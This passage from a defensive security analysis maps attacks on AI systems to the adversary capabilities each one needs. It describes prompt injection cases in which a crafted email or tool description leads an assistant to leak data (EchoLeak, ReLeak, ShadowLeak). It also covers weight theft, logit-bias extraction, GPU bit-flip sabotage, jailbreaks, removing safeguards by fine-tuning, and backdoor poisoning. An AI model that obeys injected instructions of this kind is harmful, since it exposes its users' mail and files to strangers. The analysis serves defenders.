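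No commercial provider showed customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave logprobs for only the five likeliest tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias B to four tokens, the adversary could push them into the top five beside a reference token R. If y is a reported logprob, the difference between the original scores of token i and R is

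scoreᵢ − score_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for four tokens at a time gives scores for the entire vocabulary, relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

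Google and OpenAI responded by restricting requests that combined logit bias with logprobs. The researchers had already shown that logit bias alone was enough. The adversary raises a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the size of the bias reveals the score. Their best attack without logprobs took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the best attack with them. The restriction therefore increased the number of queries needed, but the minimum requirement was still only logit bias. An analyst who had listed logprobs as a requirement would have wrongly concluded that hiding them put the attack out of scope.

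Providers that never offered logit bias, including Anthropic, were not vulnerable, according to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In the post, the researchers add that the method probably cannot be extended to the whole model, because the earlier layers are not simple multiplications. However, Carlini and colleagues suggest that other settings, such as unrestricted control over the randomness of the output, might also reveal the scores.

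### Inspect: stealing the weights

A thief who copies all of a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of 78 million dollars to train GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens, and the developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use. RAND also reports that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had permanently leaked by 2024.

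Weights are easier to protect than the architecture. They can take up terabytes, so a company has a chance of noticing someone copying them, and most employees who use a model do not need to read its weights freely. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and keeping it secret would not stop a thief for long, since the structure of the stolen weights may reveal it.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of ways to steal model weights. These include stealing credentials, running unauthorised code, compromising a supplier and recruiting an insider. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts said they knew of secret cases. It also sorted attackers into five grades by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing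 a top priority. It then asked the experts how feasible each method was for each grade.

These grades complement the nine capabilities. "Inspect" describes what an adversary could do to the weights, and RAND's estimates indicate who could do it. A company could use the estimates to decide which in-scope attacks to deal with first. But they are rounded averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

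### Influence: fine-tuning and federated learning

Customers who fine-tune a model can influence its parameters without access to the file that holds them. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment that removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents. The change affected only the customer's own version of the model. The footprint should therefore have separate entries for the customised version and the original, or it will seem that any customer can change the model that everyone uses.

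In federated learning, each participant does affect the model that everyone uses. Suppose 100 phones train a shared spam filter, and a server averages their updates:

new weights = old weights + (update₁ + update₂ + … + update₁₀₀) / 100

If a server averages updates from 100 phones, an attacker with one phone can multiply a malicious update by 100 so that the shared weights receive it at full strength. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each update. The attacker would then need more phones or more rounds of training, but would still have the "contribute" capability over the updates. Inspecting individual updates could help the server find the attacker, but many systems hide them to protect participants' privacy.

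### Make limited changes: memory faults

Rowhammer is a hardware flaw unrelated to AI. Rapidly reading one row of a memory chip can make charge leak from a neighbouring row, which turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In the GPUHammer experiments of 2025, Lin and colleagues used it against five image classifiers on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) common in workstations and available from cloud companies. The attacker rented time on the same GPU as the victim, found a faulty bit in their own memory, then released that memory so the victim's software would store the model's weights there.

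The damage depends on which bit flips. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, and one of those bits multiplies the number by 65,536 when it changes from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through every later calculation. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. Flips in less significant bits did almost nothing. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to damage, but eight random attempts were usually enough to ruin a model.

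This attack worked only with the GPU's memory error correction off. Turning it on slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent and used about 6.5 per cent of the memory, and some cloud companies left it off by default. Two other NVIDIA GPUs showed no bit flips. An analyst in 2025 could reasonably have recorded the capability "make limited changes" for a shared A6000 without error correction, and nothing for other machines.

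Two papers from 2026 made that entry out of date. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, which record the part of memory each program may use. This let the attacker's program read and write all of the GPU's memory, and the researchers used that access to copy a language model's weights. The same hardware flaw now gives an adversary the "inspect" and "make arbitrary changes" capabilities. The researchers also cut classifiers' accuracy to zero by altering one instruction in a mathematical library, which a check of the weights would not have revealed because the weights were intact.

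*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, enough to defeat error correction. The A6000's error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but three can pass as valid data. With error correction on, the attack still gave the researchers control of the GPU's memory. It also crashed the GPU about once an hour, which let an attacker make the model unavailable. All four GPUs tested were workstation models with GDDR6 memory. *GPUBreach* reports no known attack of this kind on NVIDIA's server GPUs, which use a different type of memory.

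An engineer who had recorded only "accuracy loss" in 2025 would have had to redo the threat model after each of these papers. Recording the adversary's capability instead would have left only one entry to change.

### Make arbitrary changes: tampered model files

Companies often download models from public repositories such as Hugging Face. An adversary who takes over a publisher's account can replace a model file with any other. Without such an account, an adversary can publish an altered copy under a similar name, but then has to get someone to choose it.

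A malicious model file can do harm through a backdoor in its parameters or through a program that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Some file formats can carry such a program because they store instructions for rebuilding the model as well as its numbers. When the program runs, the harm extends to everything else on the victim's computer. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face that found malicious code of this kind in 91 models and nine dataset-loading scripts.

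Formats that store only numbers prevent the second attack but not the first. A cryptographic signature shows that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. The company still has to justify its trust in the publisher, because a signature does not show that the publisher is honest or that the original model is safe.

### What open weights change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect them, so adversaries have no reason to extract or steal them. However, any attack computed from the weights comes into scope for every product that uses the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that publication is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. A security team therefore cannot later remove access to the weights from its list of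 adversary capabilities.

Anyone can also make any change to their own copy of an open model, for example by fine-tuning away its safeguards. This does not let them change the copy on someone else's server. A company that runs an open model still has to protect the integrity and availability of its copy, even though the weights are public.

Companies often customise an open model with private data, so the resulting product has a public base and a few private parameters. The public part makes the private part easier to steal. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier attack that recovered a model's private final layer when the adversary already knew the layers before it. For such a product, the analyst should list the base and the private parameters as separate components and record the "inspect" capability only for the base.

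| Attack | Minimum capability over the model | Other assets needed | What a stronger capability adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the architecture | Indirectly inspect the hyperparameters | The adversary's own inputs, and the resulting outputs or their timing | Someone who can inspect the hyperparameters can look the design up |
| Distillation | Indirectly inspect the parameters | The adversary's own inputs and the resulting outputs, in large numbers | Someone who can inspect the weights gets an exact copy without training a student |
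| Recovering the final layer | Indirectly inspect the parameters | The adversary's own inputs, including logit bias, and the resulting outputs; logprobs make it cheaper | Someone who can inspect the weights gets every layer |
| Weight theft | Inspect the weights | The architecture, if the weights do not reveal it | Someone who can also change the weights can sabotage the original |
| Sabotage by memory fault | Make limited changes to the weights, without reading them | None | Someone who can inspect the weights can choose the most damaging change |
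| Backdoor through federated learning | Contribute updates | Inputs, if victims do not supply the trigger | Someone who can change the stored weights does not have to outweigh other participants |
| Malicious code in a model file | Make limited changes to the file | None, if the victim loads the file | Someone who can make arbitrary changes can replace the model as well |

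## Capabilities over inference inputs and outputs

To make a record of an adversary's capabilities useful, an analyst needs to specify whose inputs the adversary can reach. Recording only that "outsiders can make arbitrary changes to inputs" describes normal use of a chatbot, since anyone with an account can type whatever they like. A customer who controls only their own query can probe the model or try to get forbidden answers from it. Someone who can read another customer's input can spy on that customer, and someone who can alter it can make the model act against them.

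For each component of an input, the analyst should note who can write it and who will act on the output, since these may be different people. A spammer writes the email that a filter judges, and the recipient suffers if the filter gets it wrong. An assistant that summarises a mailbox combines its user's question with text from strangers. A company's email assistant might need three entries: employees can make arbitrary changes to their own questions; anyone with an email address can contribute to the prompt when an employee asks about their mail; and whoever runs the network can observe the encrypted traffic.

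Software that saves conversations for later training needs its own entry in the threat model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that if this software runs separately from the software that sends replies, an intruder who compromises it cannot change what users receive. The intruder can still read every conversation the software saves.

### Monitor and indirectly inspect: encrypted conversations

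An eavesdropper who sees only that a laptop has connected to a chatbot can monitor its use. One who also records the size and timing of each packet of data may be able to work out the subject of the conversation. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but preserves their length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

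In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal to an adversary who can record traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and prepared 100 wordings of a question about it. They sent each wording to 28 commercial models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and intervals, and tested them on wordings of the money-laundering question not used in training.

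Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the classifier finds most of the target conversations and raises few false alarms. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, where guessing would score about 50. The lowest result was 71.2 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes were usually more revealing than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100 per cent, and timing alone gave no more than 64.3.

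A real eavesdropper would have to search through far more irrelevant conversations than the experiment included. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that for 17 models an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without any false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the experiment is too small to confirm it. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 background questions could have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the target conversations would get about 13 false alarms for every correct one. That accuracy might be too low for prosecuting anyone but high enough for a government to choose whom to watch more closely.

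OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. On GPT-4o mini, this padding cut the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending tokens in groups of five or mixing in fake packets lowered it by similar amounts, though the fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. These defences worked unusually poorly on GPT-4o mini, and grouping tokens was much more effective on most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, but the adversary still has the capability.

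Work from 2026 supports a cautious entry for traffic analysis. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and grouping defeated an older attack that reconstructed text from token lengths. It also reports that attacks like Whisper Leak succeed only to the extent that the classifier's training data covered the victim's prompt. The paper's own attack avoids this dependence by adding instructions to an agent's prompt that make its traffic pattern encode information, so the adversary must be able to add to the input as well as watch the network. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers attacks that identify which model a person is using. Rewriting the prompts reduced their accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. These attacks combine packet sizes with timing, bursts and the progress of the response, so disguising only one of these is not enough.

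Some adversaries can learn about another person's input without access to the network, using only their own queries and the time the server takes to reply. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which the attacker used the same server as the victim and sent it guesses at the victim's prompt. A fast reply suggested that the server had recently processed the same or similar text.

### Contribute: text from strangers

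Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the software that assembles a language model's prompt as its own security boundary, because the model may interpret any text in the prompt as an instruction.

Suppose an employee adds a weather tool to an AI assistant, which builds each prompt like this:

prompt = developer's instructions + tool descriptions + employee's question

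Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse this kind of case for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. The toolmaker can make any change to the tool's description but has no capability over the employee's question, which they never see. This combination gives them the "contribute" capability over the combined prompt, because they can add text to it but can't read or change the rest.

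An adversary who can add a paragraph to a tool's description may be able to use it to read some of the data in another system. For example, the description of a forecast tool might contain an instruction to check the employee's calendar before every forecast and include the entries in the request to the tool. If the employee's AI assistant follows the instruction, the toolmaker receives part of the calendar.

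#### EchoLeak and ReLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. The attacker had no account at the target company and could not query Copilot, but could email an employee who used it. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. To steal data, the attacker also needed part of Copilot's answer to reach a server they controlled, and the employee's software sent it there automatically. The attack therefore required "contribute" over the employee's input and "partially inspect" over the output.

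Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Under both ratings, an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user.

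The same access was sufficient in 2026. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three began with an unread message and an ordinary question from the victim. One sent data out of the company through an image, another through a file that Copilot created, and the third through code that Copilot ran. Microsoft closed these routes between September and November, and Cato Networks, the security company that found them, knew of no affected customers.

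A footprint written after EchoLeak would have needed no change to its input entry, because outsiders could still contribute to the inputs. It would have needed a new line in its output entries each time Copilot gained a way to load, save or send something. Fixing one route for getting data out does not remove the outsider's access to the prompt, so the analyst has to recheck the outputs whenever the product gains a feature.

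Criminals have also begun to target AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. The adversary can also be a legitimate supplier, so an analyst who assigns the "contribute" capability only to criminals would miss some cases. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company used prompts to ask agents for local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and promised to stop.

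Some injections work only if the victim does something. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an August 2026 attack that relied on malicious links, which a victim would presumably have to open. The analyst should record any such condition beside the capability, because training staff to avoid suspicious links could help against this attack but would not have helped against EchoLeak.

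### How well defences against injection hold

Aim Security's attack on Copilot got past a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser restriction that blocked images from unapproved websites. The successors to these defences also failed to block the three attacks of 2026.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives broader figures from a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it as the task's rules required. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 per cent of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. These rates depended more on a model's family and training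 than on its general ability.

A success rate of 0.5 per cent is low for a single attempt, but a product that reads email all day can face many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, since a good attacker learns from failures and a weak message may fail every time.

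The participants could also see the whole conversation, whereas the EchoLeak attacker sent an email and saw nothing until the stolen data arrived. The figures may therefore overstate how often an attacker without that view would succeed. But an attacker can practise on another system first, and attacks that worked against the most robust models also worked against other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. The competition predates the newest models, whose rates may differ.

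Defences target different parts of what an attack requires. Reddy and Gujral propose marking text from outside the company so that the model will not follow instructions in it. The outsider keeps the "contribute" capability, so this defence works only if the model ignores instructions in marked text. They also propose never combining external emails with internal documents in one prompt. This removes the capability for questions about the documents, but Copilot would then ignore some relevant mail. Microsoft's guidance assumes that models will sometimes misinterpret text, and recommends limiting their permissions, restricting where they can send data and asking a person to approve risky actions. An injection may still succeed, but the attacker would then have little to steal and no way to send it out.

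### Make limited changes: evasion and triggers

In an evasion attack on the advertisement filter, the adversary can submit any image but wants it to remain a working advertisement, so they make limited changes, such as altering each pixel too slightly for people to notice. The adversary may also alter someone else's input. For example, a person who puts a sticker on a road sign makes a limited change to the image that a passing car's camera will record, without access to the car.

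The visibility needed to find a successful change has fallen over time. Suppose the filter gives an image x a score f(x) and blocks anything above 0.5. An adversary who can inspect the parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel value. They can then move every value by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score:

new image = x − ε × sign(gradient of f at x)

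An adversary who sees only the score can estimate the gradient. They raise one pixel value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

estimated gradient for that value = (score after raising it − score after lowering it) / 2h

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so a full estimate would take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks need far fewer because they change many values at once in random directions.

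An adversary who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" can start from a harmless image that the filter allows and blend it with the prohibited advertisement. They can repeatedly halve the range of mixtures to find where the verdict changes, and ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The adversary then tries small random steps, keeping those that bring the image closer to the prohibited advertisement while the filter still allows it. The final image looks like the prohibited advertisement but passes the filter. The label-only membership inference of Choquette-Choo and colleagues relies on the same kind of search.

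Hiding the model's scores slows evasion but does not remove it from the threat model. Hiding the verdict as well may not be enough, since the adversary can prepare the image on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. A limit on queries is most useful when no good substitute exists. All these versions of the attack require at least the capability to "make limited changes" to the input, and they differ only in how much of the model or its outputs the adversary can see.

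A backdoor trigger is also a limited change to the input, but the adversary chose it before the model learned it, so they do not need to search for a change that works or see the model's scores.

### Make arbitrary changes: jailbreaking one's own session

A jailbreak attempt usually requires only an ordinary account. The user can write any query, read the answer and try again. They cannot read or edit the developer's instructions, so they can only contribute to the combined prompt, as the toolmaker does. The important difference between jailbreaking and injection is whose permissions the model uses. A jailbroken chatbot gives the attacker an answer that its provider wanted to withhold, while an assistant that follows an injected instruction acts with the victim's access to mail and files.

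Providers cannot remove this capability without closing the service, but they can filter the model's answers, suspend accounts and train the model to refuse requests. They should also list each way of reaching the model separately, because some give an attacker more control than a chat window does. A programmer who builds on a model usually writes the system prompt as well as the query, and some interfaces let customers write the opening words of the model's answer.

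The harm can spread beyond the attacker's session if the provider trains on saved conversations or if several users' agents share a memory.

### Outputs as evidence and as the next input

Adversaries who attack through their own queries normally see the results, and distillation, membership inference and label-only evasion all depend on seeing them. A provider can withhold output details such as confidence scores from most customers with little downside, but it can't withhold the outputs themselves because customers pay for them.

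Seeing someone else's outputs is harder, and not every attack requires it. An injection that makes an agent delete a file succeeds even if the adversary never sees the agent's reply, while one that steals a file needs a way for the contents to reach the adversary. These attacks should have separate entries because blocking all outgoing connections would stop the theft but not the deletion.

The route by which data leaves a system also affects who might notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that let a crafted email extract data from a connected Gmail account. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the transfer might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.

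Suppose one agent reads a company's incoming mail and writes summaries, and a second agent reads the summaries and pays invoices. An outsider can contribute to the first agent's prompt by sending an email, and so influence its summary. If the first agent quotes the email word for word, the outsider also contributes to the second agent's prompt. If it rewrites the email, the outsider only influences that prompt, but this may be enough for an attack if the summary falsely describes an invoice as approved. An analyst who examined only the second agent might conclude that outsiders cannot reach it, because it reads only internal summaries.

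Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials, and found that most of the evidence came from single agents. An attack can spread from one agent to the next because these systems pass text between agents, but how often it still works after being passed on is much less certain.

| Attack | Minimum capability over the input | Other assets needed | What a stronger capability adds |
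|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the topic of an encrypted conversation | Indirectly inspect another person's input | The size and timing of the encrypted output | Someone who can inspect the input can read the conversation |
| Prompt injection to cause an action | Contribute to another person's input | None, if the agent already has the necessary tools and permissions | Someone who can inspect the conversation can tailor the instructions to it |
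| Prompt injection to steal data | Contribute to another person's input | Part of the output, through any route that reaches the adversary | Someone who can inspect the input can read its contents without a route out |
| Evasion | Make limited changes | The resulting verdicts, or a similar model to practise on | Scores reduce the number of queries; someone who can inspect the parameters can calculate the change |
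| Using a backdoor | Make limited changes, or none if victims supply the trigger | The training data, code, model design or parameters, to plant the backdoor | Someone with full control of the input can use a more conspicuous trigger |
| Jailbreak | Contribute to the combined prompt by writing one's own query | The resulting outputs | Someone who can also write the system prompt can remove the developer's instructions |

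## Why minimum capabilities find the full range of attacks, and where the argument can fail

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compare a product's footprint only with the minimum capabilities for each attack. They say that this lets a defender identify "the full range" of backdoor attacks in scope, because an adversary who has more than the minimum can still carry out the attack. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

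1. Extra access never spoils an attack. If an attack works for an adversary with certain capabilities, it also works for one who has those capabilities and others besides.
2. The defender knows every minimum set of requirements for the attack.
3. The footprint lists every capability that an adversary could obtain.
4. An adversary can use the capabilities in the footprint together.

If all four are true, a defender who checks the minimum sets of capabilities finds every attack in scope and raises no false alarms. Checking for anything stronger can miss some of those attacks.

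The kind of error depends on which premise fails. If extra access can spoil an attack, or if nobody can use the capabilities together, the defender wrongly marks some attacks as in scope. If the defender doesn't know a minimum set, or has left a capability out of the footprint, the defender misses a real attack. Missing an attack is usually worse, because people seldom look again at an attack they have ruled out.

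### The proof

A small example shows the idea. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, a thief can get a PIN by stealing the notebook that contains it, or by intercepting transactions and breaking their weak encryption. These three steps make eight possible combinations, counting the one in which the thief does nothing, and five of the eight yield the PIN. But two minimal attacks are enough to describe all five:

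{steal notebook}, {intercept transactions, break encryption}

The paper calls attack trees like this one "coherent", meaning that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail.

The same reasoning works for capabilities. Eight asset types and nine capabilities make 72 pairs, such as "contribute to the dataset". A state is a set of pairs that an adversary might hold, including any that those pairs imply. One state is at least as strong as another if it contains all the other's pairs. This partial order is finite because there are at most 2⁷² states.

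Let W be the set of all states in which a given attack works. Since we assume that extra access never spoils an attack, W is upward-closed, meaning that if a state is in W, so is every stronger state. A minimal element of W is a state in W that contains no smaller state in W. The claim to prove is that the attack works for a footprint F exactly when F contains a minimal element of W.

- Suppose F contains a minimal element M. The attack works in M, and F is at least as strong as M, so the attack works in F.
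- Suppose the attack works in F. If F is minimal, there is nothing more to prove. If not, F contains a smaller state in which the attack works. Look at that state and ask the same question again. Each round removes at least one of at most 72 pairs, so the process has to stop, and it can stop only at a minimal element.

The second half of the argument does not use the premise about extra access, so if that premise is false, the defender may flag an attack that would fail but will still not miss one that would work.

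The list of minimum sets also cannot be any shorter. If a defender deletes a minimum set M from the list, or replaces it with a stronger set, the attack still works against a product whose footprint is exactly M, but nothing left on the list matches that product.

### A missed attack in numbers

Suppose a company trains an assistant on public web text and lets only its staff use it, on internal documents. Outsiders can contribute to the training data and do nothing else. The defender checks the five attacks on training data from the earlier section against two versions of the list. One gives the minimum capabilities. The other is inflated and says that poisoning and backdoor attacks require the ability to "make limited changes" to the dataset. An analyst could easily make this mistake, because three of the four techniques that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues collect for tampering with training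 data use that capability or a stronger one.

| Attack | Result with the minimum list | Result with the inflated list |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of quality | In scope | Missed |
| Backdoor with an ordinary trigger | In scope | Missed |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Membership inference | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Extraction | Out of scope | Out of scope |

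An analyst working from the minimum list finds two attacks, but would find none using the inflated list. With either list, the analyst correctly rules out the other three, because outsiders cannot send the assistant input or see its answers.

If the company later sells access to the assistant, customers can write their own queries and read the replies, which puts all five attacks in scope. The inflated list covers membership inference and extraction but still misses the other three.

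### Fault trees and attack graphs

Safety engineers used this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. A fault tree shows how failures of individual parts can combine to make a whole system fail. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) dates the method to the early 1960s. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the US nuclear regulator published a handbook on fault trees in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

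*BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for querying fault trees, defines a cut set as any set of basic failures that makes the system fail. A minimal cut set is one that contains no smaller cut set. If a ship loses power when both its generators fail, it also loses power when both generators and a cabin light fail, so an engineer needs to list only the two generator failures.

Fault trees also have minimal path sets, the smallest sets of parts that keep the system running if they all work. For a defender, the equivalent is the smallest set of capabilities whose removal stops the attack. The advertisement filter had four alternative routes to a backdoor, all of which also required access to inputs. The defender can stop the attack either by removing adversaries' access to inputs or by closing all four routes.

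The premise about extra access is closely related to a premise in network security called monotonicity. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) wanted to improve on attack graphs, which show every way an intruder could chain exploits together to get through a network. These graphs grew very quickly. In an earlier experiment with only five computers and eight exploits, the software took two hours to produce a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

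Ammann and colleagues assumed that using one exploit never takes away anything the intruder needs for another, so the intruder never has to backtrack. The analyst can then ignore the order of events and record only whether the intruder could obtain each advantage, such as a login on a certain machine. The same five-computer example would need at most 229 nodes. The work grows polynomially with network size instead of exponentially.

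They admitted that some attacks break the assumption. One exploit uses up a port, or connection point, on a machine between the intruder and the target. Another installs a patch that closes the hole it came through. They argued that a clever attacker could get around the first problem by switching the port back and forth, and the second by relying on the access already gained. After more than a year of encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers, their laboratory had found none that fitted the assumption worse than these two. They did not model what happens when someone catches the intruder.

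Their assumption concerns *using* an exploit, while the premise in the asset-centric argument concerns *having* a capability. The difference matters when an adversary could flood the spam filter until it stops answering. Flooding the filter would hinder evasion because the filter would no longer return verdicts, but merely having the capability does not, because the adversary can choose not to use it.

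### When stronger access gets in the way

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with stronger access may need a different technique. This is compatible with the premise as long as some technique works.

Sometimes an adversary has the minimum capability for an attack but no technique that works. Suppose a contractor can change the labels in the advertisement filter's dataset but not the images. This counts as "make limited changes", which implies "contribute", so a backdoor with an invisible trigger appears to be in scope. But the contractor cannot put the trigger into an image. They could relabel images that already show a certain party's emblem, but that is a backdoor with an ordinary trigger, which has its own entry. Listing labels and images as separate components removes the false alarm.

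Stronger access can also be easier to detect. A customer who submits images looks like any other customer, whereas an intruder in the storage system may set off an alarm. If the company then restores a backup and locks the intruder out, the intruder ends up with less access than the customer. But an intruder who also has a customer account can leave the storage alone and submit images like anyone else, and the defender can record the risk of discovery as a constraint on what the intruder can change. Neither point resolves the problem if the break-in itself is detected. The analysis then overstates the danger, so the defender loses some time but does not miss an attack.

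### Minimums that fall

The proof applies to the true minimum sets of capabilities, but a defender knows only the sets that researchers have discovered, and these can change a lot. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to calculate evasive inputs for neural networks, using full access to the model. The labels a model outputs are now enough for evasion, as they are for membership inference, and an adversary with a good substitute model may not need even those.

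A defender who recorded "inspect the parameters" as the requirement for evasion in 2013 would have ruled evasion out of scope for every product with secret parameters. That decision would later have become wrong even for products that hadn't changed.

"Out of scope" therefore means only that no known version of the attack fits the footprint. Rechecking attacks against the existing footprint is quick, but only if somebody keeps the list of requirements up to date. Dating each entry helps, as does keeping a separate list of attacks that are out of scope by a single requirement, since a small advance could bring any of them into scope. These steps don't protect against an entirely new kind of attack.

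### Access that nobody wrote down

Companies may not realise that outsiders can reach an asset. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6 per cent of practitioners said no third party could access their training data. But at least 42 per cent of that group took some of their data from public sources, and 10 per cent took more than three quarters of it there.

Anyone who can publish in those sources may be able to add to the dataset if their material passes the company's checks. The practitioners probably understood "access" to mean permission to open the finished dataset. An analyst who asks each team who has access to the data could therefore get an honest answer that leaves the footprint incomplete. It's safer to ask where each item came from and who could have put it there.

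Third-party models present a similar problem. Nearly half of the practitioners fine-tuned them, usually without being able to see how the supplier had trained them. For the product itself, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume each implied capability until the facts rule it out, but they are more lenient towards reputable suppliers. Applying the stricter rule to suppliers too would produce more false alarms but fewer misses.

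### Adversaries who do not work together

For each requirement of an attack, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' published matching procedure searches the whole footprint for a capability that satisfies it. It does not check whether one person could have all the matched capabilities.

Suppose a labelling firm can add images to the advertisement filter's dataset, but the platform bars the firm and its staff from advertising. Advertisers can submit advertisements but cannot add to the dataset. The procedure puts a backdoor in scope, although neither the firm nor any advertiser, acting alone, could both plant and use it.

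Adversaries with different access might still cooperate. An employee of the labelling firm could plant a trigger and sell it to an advertiser, so dismissing the attack would be rash. But pooling every capability treats all of the company's customers, contractors and intruders as if they were working together. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also recommend considering adversaries separately when their access differs.

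A defender can first check each attack against all the adversaries combined. An attack that is out of scope for all of them together is also out of scope for each adversary and every smaller group, because none of these has more access than the whole. The defender can set those attacks aside, then check the rest against each adversary and each group that might plausibly cooperate. Five adversaries can act alone or together in 31 ways, so the first check could save a lot of work.

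Timing can also keep capabilities from combining. Someone who gains access to the dataset after the last round of training cannot use it to plant a backdoor in that model. Attack trees can express this with a gate that requires steps to happen in order. In an example from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, a pickpocket succeeds by walking up to the victim before a traffic accident. A footprint that covers a product's whole life should record when an adversary could have each capability.

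### Ten documents or a million

The footprint has the same entry, "contribute", for a company that accepts ten documents from outsiders as for one that accepts a million. Yet the number of documents can determine whether an attack works. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a simple backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250.

The defender can fix this by dividing the capability into levels, such as "contribute up to 10 documents" and "contribute up to 1,000". Anyone who can contribute 1,000 documents can also contribute 10, so the levels are ordered and the proof still works. The thresholds are less reliable than the capabilities, so quantities are better for ranking attacks than for excluding them, unless an attack needs far more than the adversary can supply. An adversary can also get around a per-account limit by using several accounts, for example by submitting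 250 documents through 25 accounts limited to 10 each.

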